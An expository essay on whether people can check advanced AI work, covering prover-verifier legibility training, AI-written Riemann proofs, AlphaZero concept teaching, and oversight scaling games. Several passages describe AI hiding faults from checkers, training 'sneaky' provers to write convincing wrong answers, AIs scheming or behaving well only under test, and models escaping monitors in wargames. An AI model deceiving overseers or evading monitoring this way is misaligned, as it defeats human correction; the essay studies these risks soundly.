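Choi and colleagues (2024) trained a model to describe what makes a given neuron active. A neuron is one of the millions of small units in a neural network, and its activity depends on the text the network is processing. The model writes a description, such as "dates in the nineteenth century". A second model then uses only this description to predict how active the neuron will be on various pieces of text. The closer the predictions are to the neuron's real activity, the higher the description scores.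 After training on the best descriptions, a model with 8 billion parameters did better than GPT-4, which was probably far larger.

The grid engineers could score an explanation of their control software in much the same way. Suppose the assistant says the software disconnects factories before homes and never disconnects hospitals. A second program would use this explanation to predict what the software will do in thousands of simulated emergencies, and the engineers could compare the predictions with what the software actually does.

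A high score would not make the explanation safe to rely on. If the software cuts off a hospital in one situation out of a million, an explanation that leaves this out will still predict almost everything correctly. The engineers would also need an assistant that searches for exceptions. They could confirm any exception it found by running a single simulation, but if it found none, that would prove little. Explanations can also become easier for the second model to use without becoming clearer or more accurate for people. The researchers suspect that this happened to some extent in the neuron experiment.

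If developers train the AI to avoid faults the assistant catches, the AI may instead learn to hide them from the assistant. If developers use the assistant only for occasional inspections, the AI has less opportunity to learn how to fool it, but they lose an obvious way to fix the faults they find.

The proposal's final test is whether people who have used an assistant can correctly answer questions about the AI system the assistant examined. The engineers might read the explanation, close it, and predict what the software will do in 50 emergencies that the explanation doesn't mention. If they do no better than colleagues who never read it, the assistant hasn't helped them understand the software, even if its explanation scored well with another model.

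## Making AI reasoning easier for people to follow

An assistant can explain a strategy that another AI has produced. Developers can also train the AI to write strategies that need less explaining, and people can learn the ideas behind a strategy so that they can judge it themselves. With each of these, the grid engineers have to take less on trust.

Legibility is how easily a person can follow and check a piece of reasoning. Training an AI only to be right can make its reasoning less legible, as Kirchner, Chen and colleagues found in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They rewarded a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family for correct answers to primary-school maths problems. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and later in training its solutions became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became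 slower and less accurate. They did worst on the problems the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

### Training an AI to be easy to check

The researchers' remedy was a prover-verifier game. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be right. The prover's prompts instruct it to be either "helpful", by writing correct solutions that convince the verifier, or "sneaky", by writing wrong solutions that convince it.

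Training runs in rounds, and each round has two stages:

1. The developers train a new verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions.
2. They train the prover against this verifier, giving it one of the two roles at random for each problem.

Suppose a solution scores two points above the average for its problem. A helpful prover gains two points if the solution is correct and loses two if it is wrong, and a sneaky prover gets the reverse. In either role, the prover loses one point for any solution that scores no better than average, so correctness affects the reward only when the solution is more convincing than average. The researchers also tried a reward that gave priority to whether the solution fit the prover's role. That worked less well, probably because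 the two roles developed different styles, and the verifier could tell them apart without learning what makes a solution correct.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to spot. In one problem, two flatmates are painting 1,150 square feet and sharing the cost. A gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. They need 2.875 gallons, so they should buy three and pay $75 each. The sneaky prover wrote that 1,150 divided by 400 is 3.25, then worked correctly from that wrong figure, rounding it up to four gallons and concluding that each flatmate should pay $100.

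In the main test, 75 people made almost 16,000 judgements of solutions, again with 45 seconds per solution. They became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as its training went on. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those the model wrote before this training, and far more of them were correct. This is encouraging because the prover's training relied on a small AI's judgements, not people's. Training the prover only to convince the verifier, without the two roles, did not clearly improve people's judgements.

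The helpful prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. This loss can be worth accepting, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one AI writes 90 good repair schedules out of 100, but they are so hard to follow that engineers accept 60% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones, ending up with 54 good schedules and 4 bad ones. Another AI writes only 80 good schedules out of 100, but they are easier to follow, so the engineers accept 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, ending up with 72 good schedules and 2 bad ones.

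The result has several limits. The problems were easy, and people with more time or a calculator might have coped better with the unintelligible solutions. The method also depended on the two models' relative size. It worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover did not get better at resisting tricks. Better settings might have fixed both problems.

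Because the helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different instructions, this training also teaches the model to write wrong solutions that look right. In a pilot study, people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds. The study had only ten participants, who judged the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness may have contributed.

The developers also need the correct answers during training, and nobody has those for a new grid strategy. Kenton and colleagues tested debate training without correct answers in 2026, but they measured the accuracy of the resulting answers, not whether people found them easier to check.

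Kirchner and colleagues suggest that developers might avoid the tax by letting one model reason freely and training another to turn its reasoning into a clear justification. They also warn that training the first model to make its reasoning look good could teach it to hide its intentions. Developers read a model's reasoning partly to find out what it is doing, and this may be getting harder. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than before, meaning less useful for detecting what the model was doing.

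### Explaining a proof that a machine wrote

When people have a formal proof, they already know it is correct and can try to make it understandable. A human author usually does much of this work while finding the proof. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* explains that months of failed attempts teach the author which steps matter, and this shapes the finished paper. The mathematician Terence Tao calls this insight a "penumbra" and says a machine's proof can pass every check without it. In August, Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine gave up on a paper by Claude after two hours because it was too complicated.

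Some AI proofs are much simpler than they look. In October 2026, OpenAI released a 49-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann Hypothesis. A few weeks later, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had reduced the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante. Most of the 49 pages were evidently unnecessary for someone who knew the field, though the shorter version may rely on results that other readers would have to look up.

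The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has shrunk by a similar proportion, but it was so long to begin with that it is still far from readable. Levent Alpöge released it without a written version, which he joked would take more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real figure at 60,000. Alpöge bet that most of the proof was unnecessary. His colleagues made a more readable version with Claude's help, but it still has 300,000 lines and would take more than 800 hours to read at ten seconds a line.

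Radziwiłł had to understand the argument to shorten it, but the Lean proof could be shortened without anyone understanding it, because an AI can try one change after another while a proof checker confirms that the theorem still follows. Techno-Science notes this advantage but adds that even the shorter code is far from an argument written for mathematicians to study. A program can measure a proof's length and check its validity, but it can't measure whether a mathematician will understand it.

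The most informative attempt at an explanation so far is by Michael Rubinstein, who had also checked the Lean proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), he describes a 265-page draft guide written with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide covers only the original Riemann hypothesis and uses the style of classical number theory. It shows that the hypothesis follows from two estimates and one main inequality, which is an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers. It proves the estimates from published theorems, but only reduces the main inequality to 13 further statements, none of which it proves outright.

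A reader of the draft can therefore follow how the argument ends, but must rely on the Lean proof for the hardest part. This is progress, because 13 statements in ordinary mathematical language are much easier to work on than 17 million lines of code. The statements also give other mathematicians a list of what they still need to explain.

Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a shorter account by Rubinstein, which sets out the basic argument in 15 steps. One of its central ideas is to construct mathematical objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large. These requirements can conflict. For example, the only whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and smaller than 1,000 in size is zero.

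Other people have produced complete expositions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI did much of the writing, and by the start of December nobody had independently reviewed either one in full. An exposition can contain mistakes even when the Lean proof is correct, as Alpöge acknowledged about his own four-page note. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he took his account of Claude's contributions from a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense".

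Before this proof existed, an interviewer asked de Moura and others how they would feel about a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Lean accepted and nobody understood. Head Topics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* reports that de Moura thought researchers could divide it up and study one part at a time. Lean makes this easier because every lemma has an exact statement, so a mathematician can study one lemma and take the others as given. The proof checkers have already confirmed that the parts fit together, which people can't assume when they split up a plan for a power grid.

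In the same interviews, Daniel Litt said people might not understand a proof because it is poorly explained, or because it is so complicated that nobody could read it in a lifetime. De Moura's method helps when the explanation is poor. If the proof is too complicated, people could understand every part they look at and still never reach the end. The Lean code was shortened rapidly, which suggests that poor explanation is at least part of the problem. But in early December, International Business Times reported that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, believes no human yet fully understands the proof.

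### A human-written proof that nobody can check yet

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, released a 940-page draft by the mathematician Alessandro Masullo. Masullo had spent almost 12 years working on a proof of a generalised Riemann Hypothesis that covers more functions than Alpöge's. In *Hurried Announcement* (ravivakil, 2026), Vakil wrote that the work was "all human, with no AI" and asked others to check it, put it into formal language and fill any small gaps.

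The draft's standing is uncertain. Brian Conrad, Masullo's former doctoral adviser, had studied it for months and called it credible, without major gaps, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. But Masullo himself said it was in no state to submit or circulate. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that, according to a note on page 522, the main theorems about the zeros still have to be stated and proved. About eight hours after releasing the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. He took no position on whether the strategy was sound.

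On 29 November, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) still described Masullo's draft as incomplete, with gaps in its logic, so it is not a second proof of the hypothesis. An earlier attempt by Masullo had failed. He can explain why he expects his argument to work, but a proof checker can't check steps he hasn't written. Alpöge's proof has passed those checks, although he can't yet explain all of it.

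### Teaching people what an AI has learned

A good explanation helps the engineers judge one strategy. If they learn a new idea from the AI, they may be able to judge many later strategies without help, which enlarges the unaided checkable set. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach people new ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person.

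They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero explores possible continuations before it moves, so the researchers could compare the line of play it preferred with lines it rejected. At each position, the activity inside its neural network amounts to a long list of numbers, z. The researchers looked for another list, v, such that

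v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from a rejected one, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. They picked the v whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most of the entries at zero. Each v is a candidate for a concept, something the preferred line has more of. With the inequality reversed, it is something AlphaZero tries to avoid.

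The researchers tested whether each candidate could be taught to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, which studied example positions for the concept and then tried new ones. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also wanted concepts that people didn't already have, so they tested whether they could reconstruct each v more accurately from positions in AlphaZero's games than from positions in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2% of the original ones.

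Four of the world's best players then took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player solved four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words.

One concept was to provoke a weakness. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king, which justified the seemingly wasted move. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the weakness, the same sacrifice would lose. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the idea "clever".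 This player solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the training and two of the four new ones afterwards.

All four players improved:

| Player | Right before | Right after | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

These percentages work out to 13 of 52 puzzles solved before and 24 of 52 after, across all four players. The gain is substantial, but the new puzzles may have been easier, and there was no control group. An answer also counted as right only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the players may have learned its general style, such as giving more weight to space and less to keeping pieces, instead of the particular concepts. The researchers ruled out a similar explanation for the AI student by training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it much less,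 but they did not run this comparison with people.

The teaching didn't always work. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the training but missed its move in a later puzzle on the same concept. Players also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. Schut and colleagues suspect that the players returned to familiar strategies. Some of AlphaZero's choices may also be impossible to teach, because it can enter complicated positions that a person would avoid because they lack the time to calculate. The grid engineers might learn to recognise a dangerous pattern of loads from examples, but not to work through a million combinations of switches in their heads.

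### When a clear explanation is not the real reason

A person can fully understand an AI's explanation and still be wrong about why the AI did something, because the explanation may not be faithful, meaning it may not give the AI's real reasons. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from legibility, because people can use a legible solution to check whether the answer is right, however the AI reached it. They add that correctness matters more than legibility in high-stakes settings.

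When an explanation is a complete argument, people can judge it without knowing whether it matches the AI's reasoning. If Radziwiłł's half page proves the theorem, it doesn't matter whether OpenAI's model reasoned the same way. If Rubinstein proves his 13 statements, his guide will be a proof even if it differs from the Lean version. Explanations of plans are rarely this complete, so people also use them to predict what the AI will do in cases they haven't checked.

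Suppose the AI recommends keeping an old power station open and says the reason is that the station could supply a hospital if a nearby line failed. The engineers confirm that it could. But the AI's actual reason is that the station's sensors produce tidy data, which raises the AI's forecasting score. The recommendation may still be a good one this winter. Once the engineers build a second line to the hospital, though, they will expect the AI to stop recommending the station, and it will keep recommending it because the sensors still raise its score.

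They can test the explanation by changing the facts in a simulation. If they add the second line, the AI should no longer recommend keeping the station. If they make the station's sensors less reliable, the recommendation should stay the same, since sensors play no role in the explanation. In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the model's summaries never mentioned nationality, but changing only the nationality on the original applications would have shown that the decisions depended on it.

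A concept may be present in a network's activity without affecting what the network does. Researchers can test whether it has an effect by changing that activity. Schut and colleagues added a small amount of v to AlphaZero's internal activity while it chose moves in standard puzzles, 100 for each strategic theme. AlphaZero found the right move more often when they added the v for the puzzle's theme, which is good evidence that the concept influences its play. They tested only themes that people had already named, so the result supports their method in general but does not confirm that the concepts they taught to the grandmasters influence AlphaZero's moves.

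None of these tests is conclusive. If the AI had two sufficient reasons to keep the station, removing one would not change its decision, even though that reason was real. An AI that recognises a simulation might behave as its explanation predicts only while people are testing it. The engineers also couldn't test whether the sensors matter unless they had thought of the sensors first.

In some cases the engineers can avoid relying on the AI's account of its reasons. If the explanation is a set of switching rules, they can install a simple program that follows those rules instead of the AI's own software. The rules they checked would then be the real reason for every switch. They would lose whatever the AI's software does better than the rules, which is another form of the legibility tax.

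## How far the checkable set can grow

Proof checkers, critics and explanations help only if checking something takes less effort than producing it. If this holds for most strategies, people can keep enlarging the checkable set as AI improves. But if the most valuable strategies are at least as hard to check as to produce, better tools will recover little of the lost competitiveness.

### Is checking easier than producing?

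In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, argued that human checking fails where it matters most, which for him was an act powerful enough to stop every other developer from building an AI that destroys the world. People can't carry out such an act today, so an AI would have to rely on facts about the world that they don't know, and without those facts they couldn't work out what its plan would lead to. If they could foresee all of the plan's effects, Yudkowsky argued, the AI would have to be much weaker than they are in that field. He concluded that no AI output is both powerful enough to save the world and checkable by humans.

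Yudkowsky also gave the example of showing an air conditioner's design to someone from the thirteenth century. She could examine every part and still not see why cold air comes out, because she doesn't know the physics. She could test the design by building one and feeling the air, but he doesn't expect people to get a second try if a world-changing plan goes wrong.

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the original debate proposal, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that the claim about checking was probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because checking is much easier than producing in almost every field of research and development. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea that she would never have had herself. Confirming that quantum mechanics explains the known observations is far easier than inventing it. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher,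 treats this as a general principle for supervising AI in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, although anyone can quickly see whether the website works.

John Wentworth, who also works on AI safety, objects in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the intuition that checking is easier than producing comes from thinking about problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify by definition. Outside NP, checking can be harder. It is easy to write a program that stops, but no general method exists for checking whether a given program will stop. Wentworth also argues that a shopper may be unable to tell which fridge is best for her even if an AI gives her a proof, because she doesn't understand her own long-term values well enough to know whether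 the proof describes them correctly. And if a product that depends on 100 people doing their jobs perfectly fails, one of them may be unable to tell whether his part was at fault.

The example about programs that stop is less of a problem for the grid engineers than it seems, because they don't have to judge every possible program. They can accept only software in which every loop has a fixed maximum number of repetitions, which a short program can confirm. This rules out some good programs, which is part of the loss of competitiveness. The fridge is a harder case because the shopper lacks a specification, and a simpler fridge wouldn't provide one.

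Wentworth also thinks that much of expertise is knowing which questions to ask. Anyone can see that a website works, but someone who knows nothing about security won't think to ask how it stores passwords. Several of Christiano's examples involve a checker who already works in the field.

Checking is harder still when the author wants the checker to make a mistake. Alfred Kempe wasn't trying to fool anybody with his 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, yet mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before one of them found the flaw. Christiano responds that building useless computer hardware that looks useful is much harder than building useful hardware, and that people can recognise a good argument against the fake more easily than anyone can design the fake. A critic or an opposing debater still has to find that argument. In theory, debate lets a limited judge decide problems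 well beyond NP, as far as PSPACE, but only if both sides argue perfectly.

Christiano and Yudkowsky could both be partly right, because checking can be easier than producing and still be too hard. Suppose checking a strategy takes 1% of the work of producing it. Checking then takes ten hours if the strategy took 1,000 hours to produce, but 100 years if an AI did the equivalent of 10,000 years of engineering to produce it.

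In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) had eight language models write mathematics questions, answer one another's questions and criticise the answers. They used the verdicts of GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, as the standard for correctness. The models' accuracy at answering ranged from 16% to 99%, but their criticisms agreed with GPT-5.4 between 88% and 96% of the time. This is some evidence that even weak models can spot errors they would probably have made themselves. However, GPT-5.4 may share some of the models' mistakes, and mathematics is unusually easy to check.

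### What makes a task checkable

Checking goes best where people can state exactly what they want, find out quickly whether they have got it and undo the result if they haven't. Tasks differ a great deal in these respects:

| Task | Is there an exact specification? | How soon do mistakes show? | Can people undo them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem with an agreed statement | Yes | Minutes to hours | Yes |
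| Changing an ordinary website | Partly | Hours to months | Usually, unless private data leaks |
| Installing new grid software | For line loads, but not for "a safe winter" | Seconds to years | The software, yes; harm from a blackout, no |
| Approving a new drug | Partly | Weeks to decades | Patients can stop taking it, but some harm may last |
| Stopping everyone from building dangerous AI | No | Perhaps too late | Probably not |

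A task doesn't need all of these features. People can change a website without an exact specification, because they will soon notice most faults and can restore the old version. A proof about line loads, by contrast, is useful because the engineers can have it before they install anything. Much of the disagreement arises because Yudkowsky's example has none of the three features, while most research and development gives people quick feedback or another try.

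People can also make a task more checkable without understanding the strategy any better. If the engineers keep the old control system running beside the new one, they can reverse many mistakes within seconds by switching back. They can then approve software they would otherwise have had to reject, though switching back won't help if the fault damages equipment first.

### A gap in every trusted checker

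Even with an exact specification, no checking tool can settle everything. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that an AI can't have all of the following properties:

- **Accuracy:** it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- **Trust:** the people who use it assume that it is accurate.
- **Human-level reasoning:** it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

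Their proof adapts famous arguments by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Suppose the engineers use an AI called A to tell them whether programs always stop. In the simplest version, A always answers, and always gives the same answer to the same question. Someone then writes a program, G, that asks A about G itself:

```
program G:
    if A(G) = "always stops":
        repeat forever
    else:
        stop
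```

If A outputs that G always stops, G runs forever and A is wrong, so an accurate A can't give that output. If A gives any other output, G stops at once. G therefore always stops, but A can never confirm it. The engineers can follow this argument and know that G stops, so they have solved a problem that A can't.

Their conclusion depends on trusting A. If A makes mistakes, it might wrongly approve G, and G would then run forever. Someone who isn't sure that A is accurate can't complete the argument. This is why the theorem concerns trusted systems as well as accurate ones.

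Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to AIs that answer partly at random and, under some conditions, to other questions about programs, such as whether one ever enters a harmful state. They also prove a version with a time limit, in which, for any limit T, people can give a short proof that a particular program does not stop within T steps, but A would have to run for almost T steps before it could give that answer. Developers could train a new version of A to recognise G, but then someone could write the same kind of program about the new version.

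This theorem doesn't rule out useful checking, because it concerns the worst case, like the theorem by Bastounis and colleagues about translation. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that A could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. G is also an odd program, built to do the opposite of what A predicts. The engineers could refuse to let grid software consult the tool that is checking it, though they would have to watch for less obvious cases, such as a plan to install automatically whatever future updates the tool approves. When A answers "don't know", they must reject the program under the requirement, so they may lose a good strategy but don't let in a bad one. The theorem therefore shows that the tool-assisted checkable set will never include everything, but gives no reason to think it must stay small.

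### The boundary of comprehension

Marro and colleagues describe a "post-comprehension regime", in which people can no longer write questions hard enough for leading AIs, supply the right answers or mark a whole solution. They argue that calculators, search engines and AI assistants extend the practical limit of what people can verify but don't remove it. A person still has to operate the tools, interpret the results and trust the software, and this eventually becomes too much work as solutions get longer.

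That is convincing for a plan people have to check piece by piece. But the work of checking doesn't always grow with the length of the solution. In Lean, the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis is the same length whether its proof has 76,000 lines or 17 million. When a proof checker can do the rest, the length and difficulty of the statement and its definitions limit what people can check.

Marro and colleagues also argue that using AI to write formal proofs only moves the problem. If a proof is short enough to inspect, people could have checked it informally. If it is too long, "we are forced to trust the AI system we were trying to evaluate". The checks on the Riemann proof give good reason to doubt this. Nobody could read all 17 million lines, but several independent proof checkers accepted the proof, so people didn't have to trust Claude. Checking a longer proof takes more computing time,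 but it doesn't require more trust in the proof's author.

The argument is stronger for anything proof checkers can't settle. Marro and colleagues warn that a specification may be wrong and that many important tasks are hard to formalise, and independent checkers solve neither problem. People would also have to trust the AI if it could get a false proof past every checker, as the Collatz "disproof" got past two.

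Their own proposal is to stop asking people to judge whole answers. An answer counts as correct if no critic can point to a specific error that a judge confirms within a fixed budget. The judge might only have to decide whether one counterexample works. In the experiment, the models produced 2,464 answers to one another's questions. Panels of AI judges settled most disputes unanimously, leaving people only 61 to decide in the main run. The ranking of the models hardly changed when GPT-3.5, by far the weakest of them, took over as the final judge. This is encouraging for people overseeing a more capable AI, but the final judge had too few cases to change the ranking much.

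A wrong answer can survive criticism. GPT-5.4 compared pairs of answers to the same question, using only answers that nobody had shown to be wrong, and found that the two answers contradicted each other in about 4% of pairs. At least one answer in each of those pairs had to be wrong. When the answers came from two leading models, at most 0.4% of pairs were contradictory. Those models may be right more often, but they could also share mistakes that comparing their answers would not reveal.

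### A race between checking and capability

People can get better at checking and still fall further behind. Take the earlier figures for customer-hours of blackout avoided per year on the grid, and suppose they rise as AI improves (all in millions, and all invented):

| | Best strategy the AI can find | Best strategy people can check with tools | Competitiveness cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
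| In two years | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| In four years | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| In six years | 21 | 15 | 6 |

Over the first four years, the best checkable strategy becomes twice as good, but the competitiveness lost by requiring a checkable strategy also doubles. This loss grows whenever the AI's best strategy improves by more than the best checkable one. Here it eventually falls, because the region has only 22 million customer-hours of blackout to prevent, which limits how much the AI's best strategy can improve. Competition between companies or armies may have no such limit, since a strategy's value there depends on beating rivals, who may not follow the requirement.

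Some researchers see oversight mainly as a trade-off between the quality of checks and the effort they take. On this view, people could understand almost any single action an AI takes if they investigated it for long enough, but they can't put that much work into each of thousands of actions. Tools should therefore let people check actions better with the same amount of work.

Suppose the engineers have 1,000 hours per month to check 100 software updates. A careful review takes 40 hours and catches 95% of serious faults, while a quick one takes ten hours and catches 60%. They can review 25 updates carefully or all 100 quickly. If a tool helps the quick review catch 95% of serious faults, they can check every update well. But if the AI then proposes 400 updates per month, they can again check only a quarter of them.

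This is a good way to think about routine code, where a patient expert could usually work out what the AI has done. It is less helpful for a strategy that relies on unknown science. The thirteenth-century observer could not have learned why the air comes out cold by studying the design for longer, unless she discovered the physics in that time.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as AI improves. In their games, one language model, the Guard, has to catch or stop another, the Houdini. They gave each model a separate rating for each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

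1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins about one game in 11. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, using scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. From the trends, they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseer started 400 points below the other AI in general ability:

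| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change to a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge could be right half the time by guessing. The estimates fall further when the AI being overseen is stronger.

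The trends also differed between games. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no more persuasive. In the code game, attackers gained more from general ability than Guards did. Stronger attackers were no better at hiding their changes, but their changes worked more often. Engels and colleagues recommend choosing forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from greater ability than its opponent does.

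They also considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted AI oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees one that is stronger still. The chain works only if every step does. In a simple version of their model, each extra point of general ability is worth one point in the game for either side. Suppose Guards have a 400-point advantage over Houdinis of equal ability. Overseeing an AI that is 400 points more capable then works 50% of the time in one step. With two steps of 200 points, each works 76% of the time, so both work 58% of the time. Four steps are worse than two, at 52%. If Guards have no advantage at equal ability, one step works 9% of the time and two steps only 6%. A chain therefore doesn't help if the form of oversight doesn't already favour the overseer at equal ability.

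These figures aren't forecasts for real systems, because the models are now old, the games were simple and the researchers instructed the models to deceive. In the wargames, a language model also decided what happened, so the players only had to come up with a convincing story about an escape. Even with better measurements, people using a chain would have to accept an AI's judgement of strategies they haven't checked, because other AIs check the stronger ones.

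### A temporary stage or a permanent rule

If the competitive disadvantage of requiring checkable work keeps growing, people will increasingly want to let AIs make judgements that humans can't check. Supporters of this see the requirement as temporary. AIs would first earn trust through work that people can check, and people would then rely on them for the rest.

Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, expects that not deferring to AIs will become less and less competitive, and eventually infeasible. Its *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* proposes deferring to AIs that are no more capable than top human experts, because stronger ones would be harder to oversee and more likely to be scheming, meaning secretly working towards goals of their own. These AIs would do nearly all the work of making their successors safe, managing other risks and deciding strategy. People would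 keep control of long-term questions, such as how to govern the world, and could still correct the AIs.

The first AIs would only have to be good enough to make the next ones wiser and more trustworthy, so that each generation improved on the last. Redwood calls this the "Basin of Good Deference". The article tentatively estimates that AIs this good would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, even with only about a month's lead over rivals.

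The article mostly assumes that developers have dealt with scheming separately, which is a big assumption. Its author considers deferring to AIs in a rush a huge risk and would much prefer more time for safety work. The author is fairly confident that something like the basin exists but isn't sure how it works or how easy it is to reach. People also can't effectively check the most important part of the job, which is making later AIs trustworthy.

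The first argument against handing over is that a clean record proves little. Suppose the engineers have checked 1,000 of an AI's strategies and found nothing wrong. If the next strategies are similar, the engineers can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of them are bad. If 0.3% are bad, there is a 26% chance that the next 100 include at least one bad strategy. But the next strategies may not be similar, especially if the AI is deceptive in the way Bostrom described. Yudkowsky similarly argues that an AI that behaves well while it is too weak to do much harm may not continue to do so once it is strong enough.

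Even a small risk of permanent harm adds up when it is repeated. Engels and colleagues calculate how long people would keep control of AI if each new round of oversight carried the same risk of losing it for good. With a 1% risk per round, the chance of still being in control drops below half after 69 rounds. Handing over may also be hard to reverse because engineers who no longer check the grid software will gradually lose the ability to do it.

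But a permanent rule isn't necessarily safer if people won't keep to it. Once the requirement becomes burdensome enough, they may drop it suddenly, in an emergency or because a competitor has done so. Redwood also discusses partial deference, in which people rely on AIs for some tasks and keep control of others. The grid engineers could start by relying on AIs for decisions where mistakes show up quickly and do little harm, such as the order in which crews inspect power lines. They would continue to check the software that controls the switches.

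Deferring to an AI is itself a strategy, so under the requirement, people would first have to be able to check the case for it. For line inspections, they could let the AI choose the order in half the region for a year and compare how many faults crews find in each half. There is no comparable trial for handing over the job of making future AIs safe, because a failure might show up only after people had lost the power to reverse the decision.

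## Whether tool-assisted checking is human understanding

A grid engineer can approve control software because a proof checker accepted it, without understanding why the software works. Philosophers and mathematicians have argued about whether this matters since 1976, when computers helped prove the four color theorem.

She may know that the strategy passed, because she has seen the verdict "proved" beside the theorem about line loads. She may also know why the check is reliable: a small program examines every step, separately written checkers agreed, and someone checked the table of limits against the season. And she may understand why the strategy works. Suppose the plan keeps homes supplied on the coldest evenings by holding water back in a hydroelectric reservoir all day and releasing it at about six o'clock. If she knows this, she can work out that a dry autumn would be a problem, which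 she couldn't do from the verdict alone, however much she knew about proof checkers.

People can have one of these without the others. When Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, he had not yet mastered it, but he knew that Lean had accepted it and had good reason to rely on Lean. Andrew Wiles was in the opposite position when he presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. After seven years of work, he understood his strategy better than anyone, but he was wrong to think it was complete. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* recounts that a reviewer found a serious flaw, which took Wiles another year to repair.

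### Surveyability and the four-colour theorem

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They showed by hand that it must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. They then used a computer to show that it can't contain any of them, because a four-colouring of a smaller map would always lead to a four-colouring of the whole, so no map needs five colours.

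The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians had never before accepted an argument like the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem. Traditional proofs are surveyable, meaning that a person can follow and understand them from beginning to end. Nobody could do this for the computer's part of the proof. Mathematicians accepted it because they believed that a working machine had run a correct program, which is a belief about a physical object. Tymoczko concluded that the proof had brought experiment into mathematics, and that calling the theorem proved changed the meaning of "proof".

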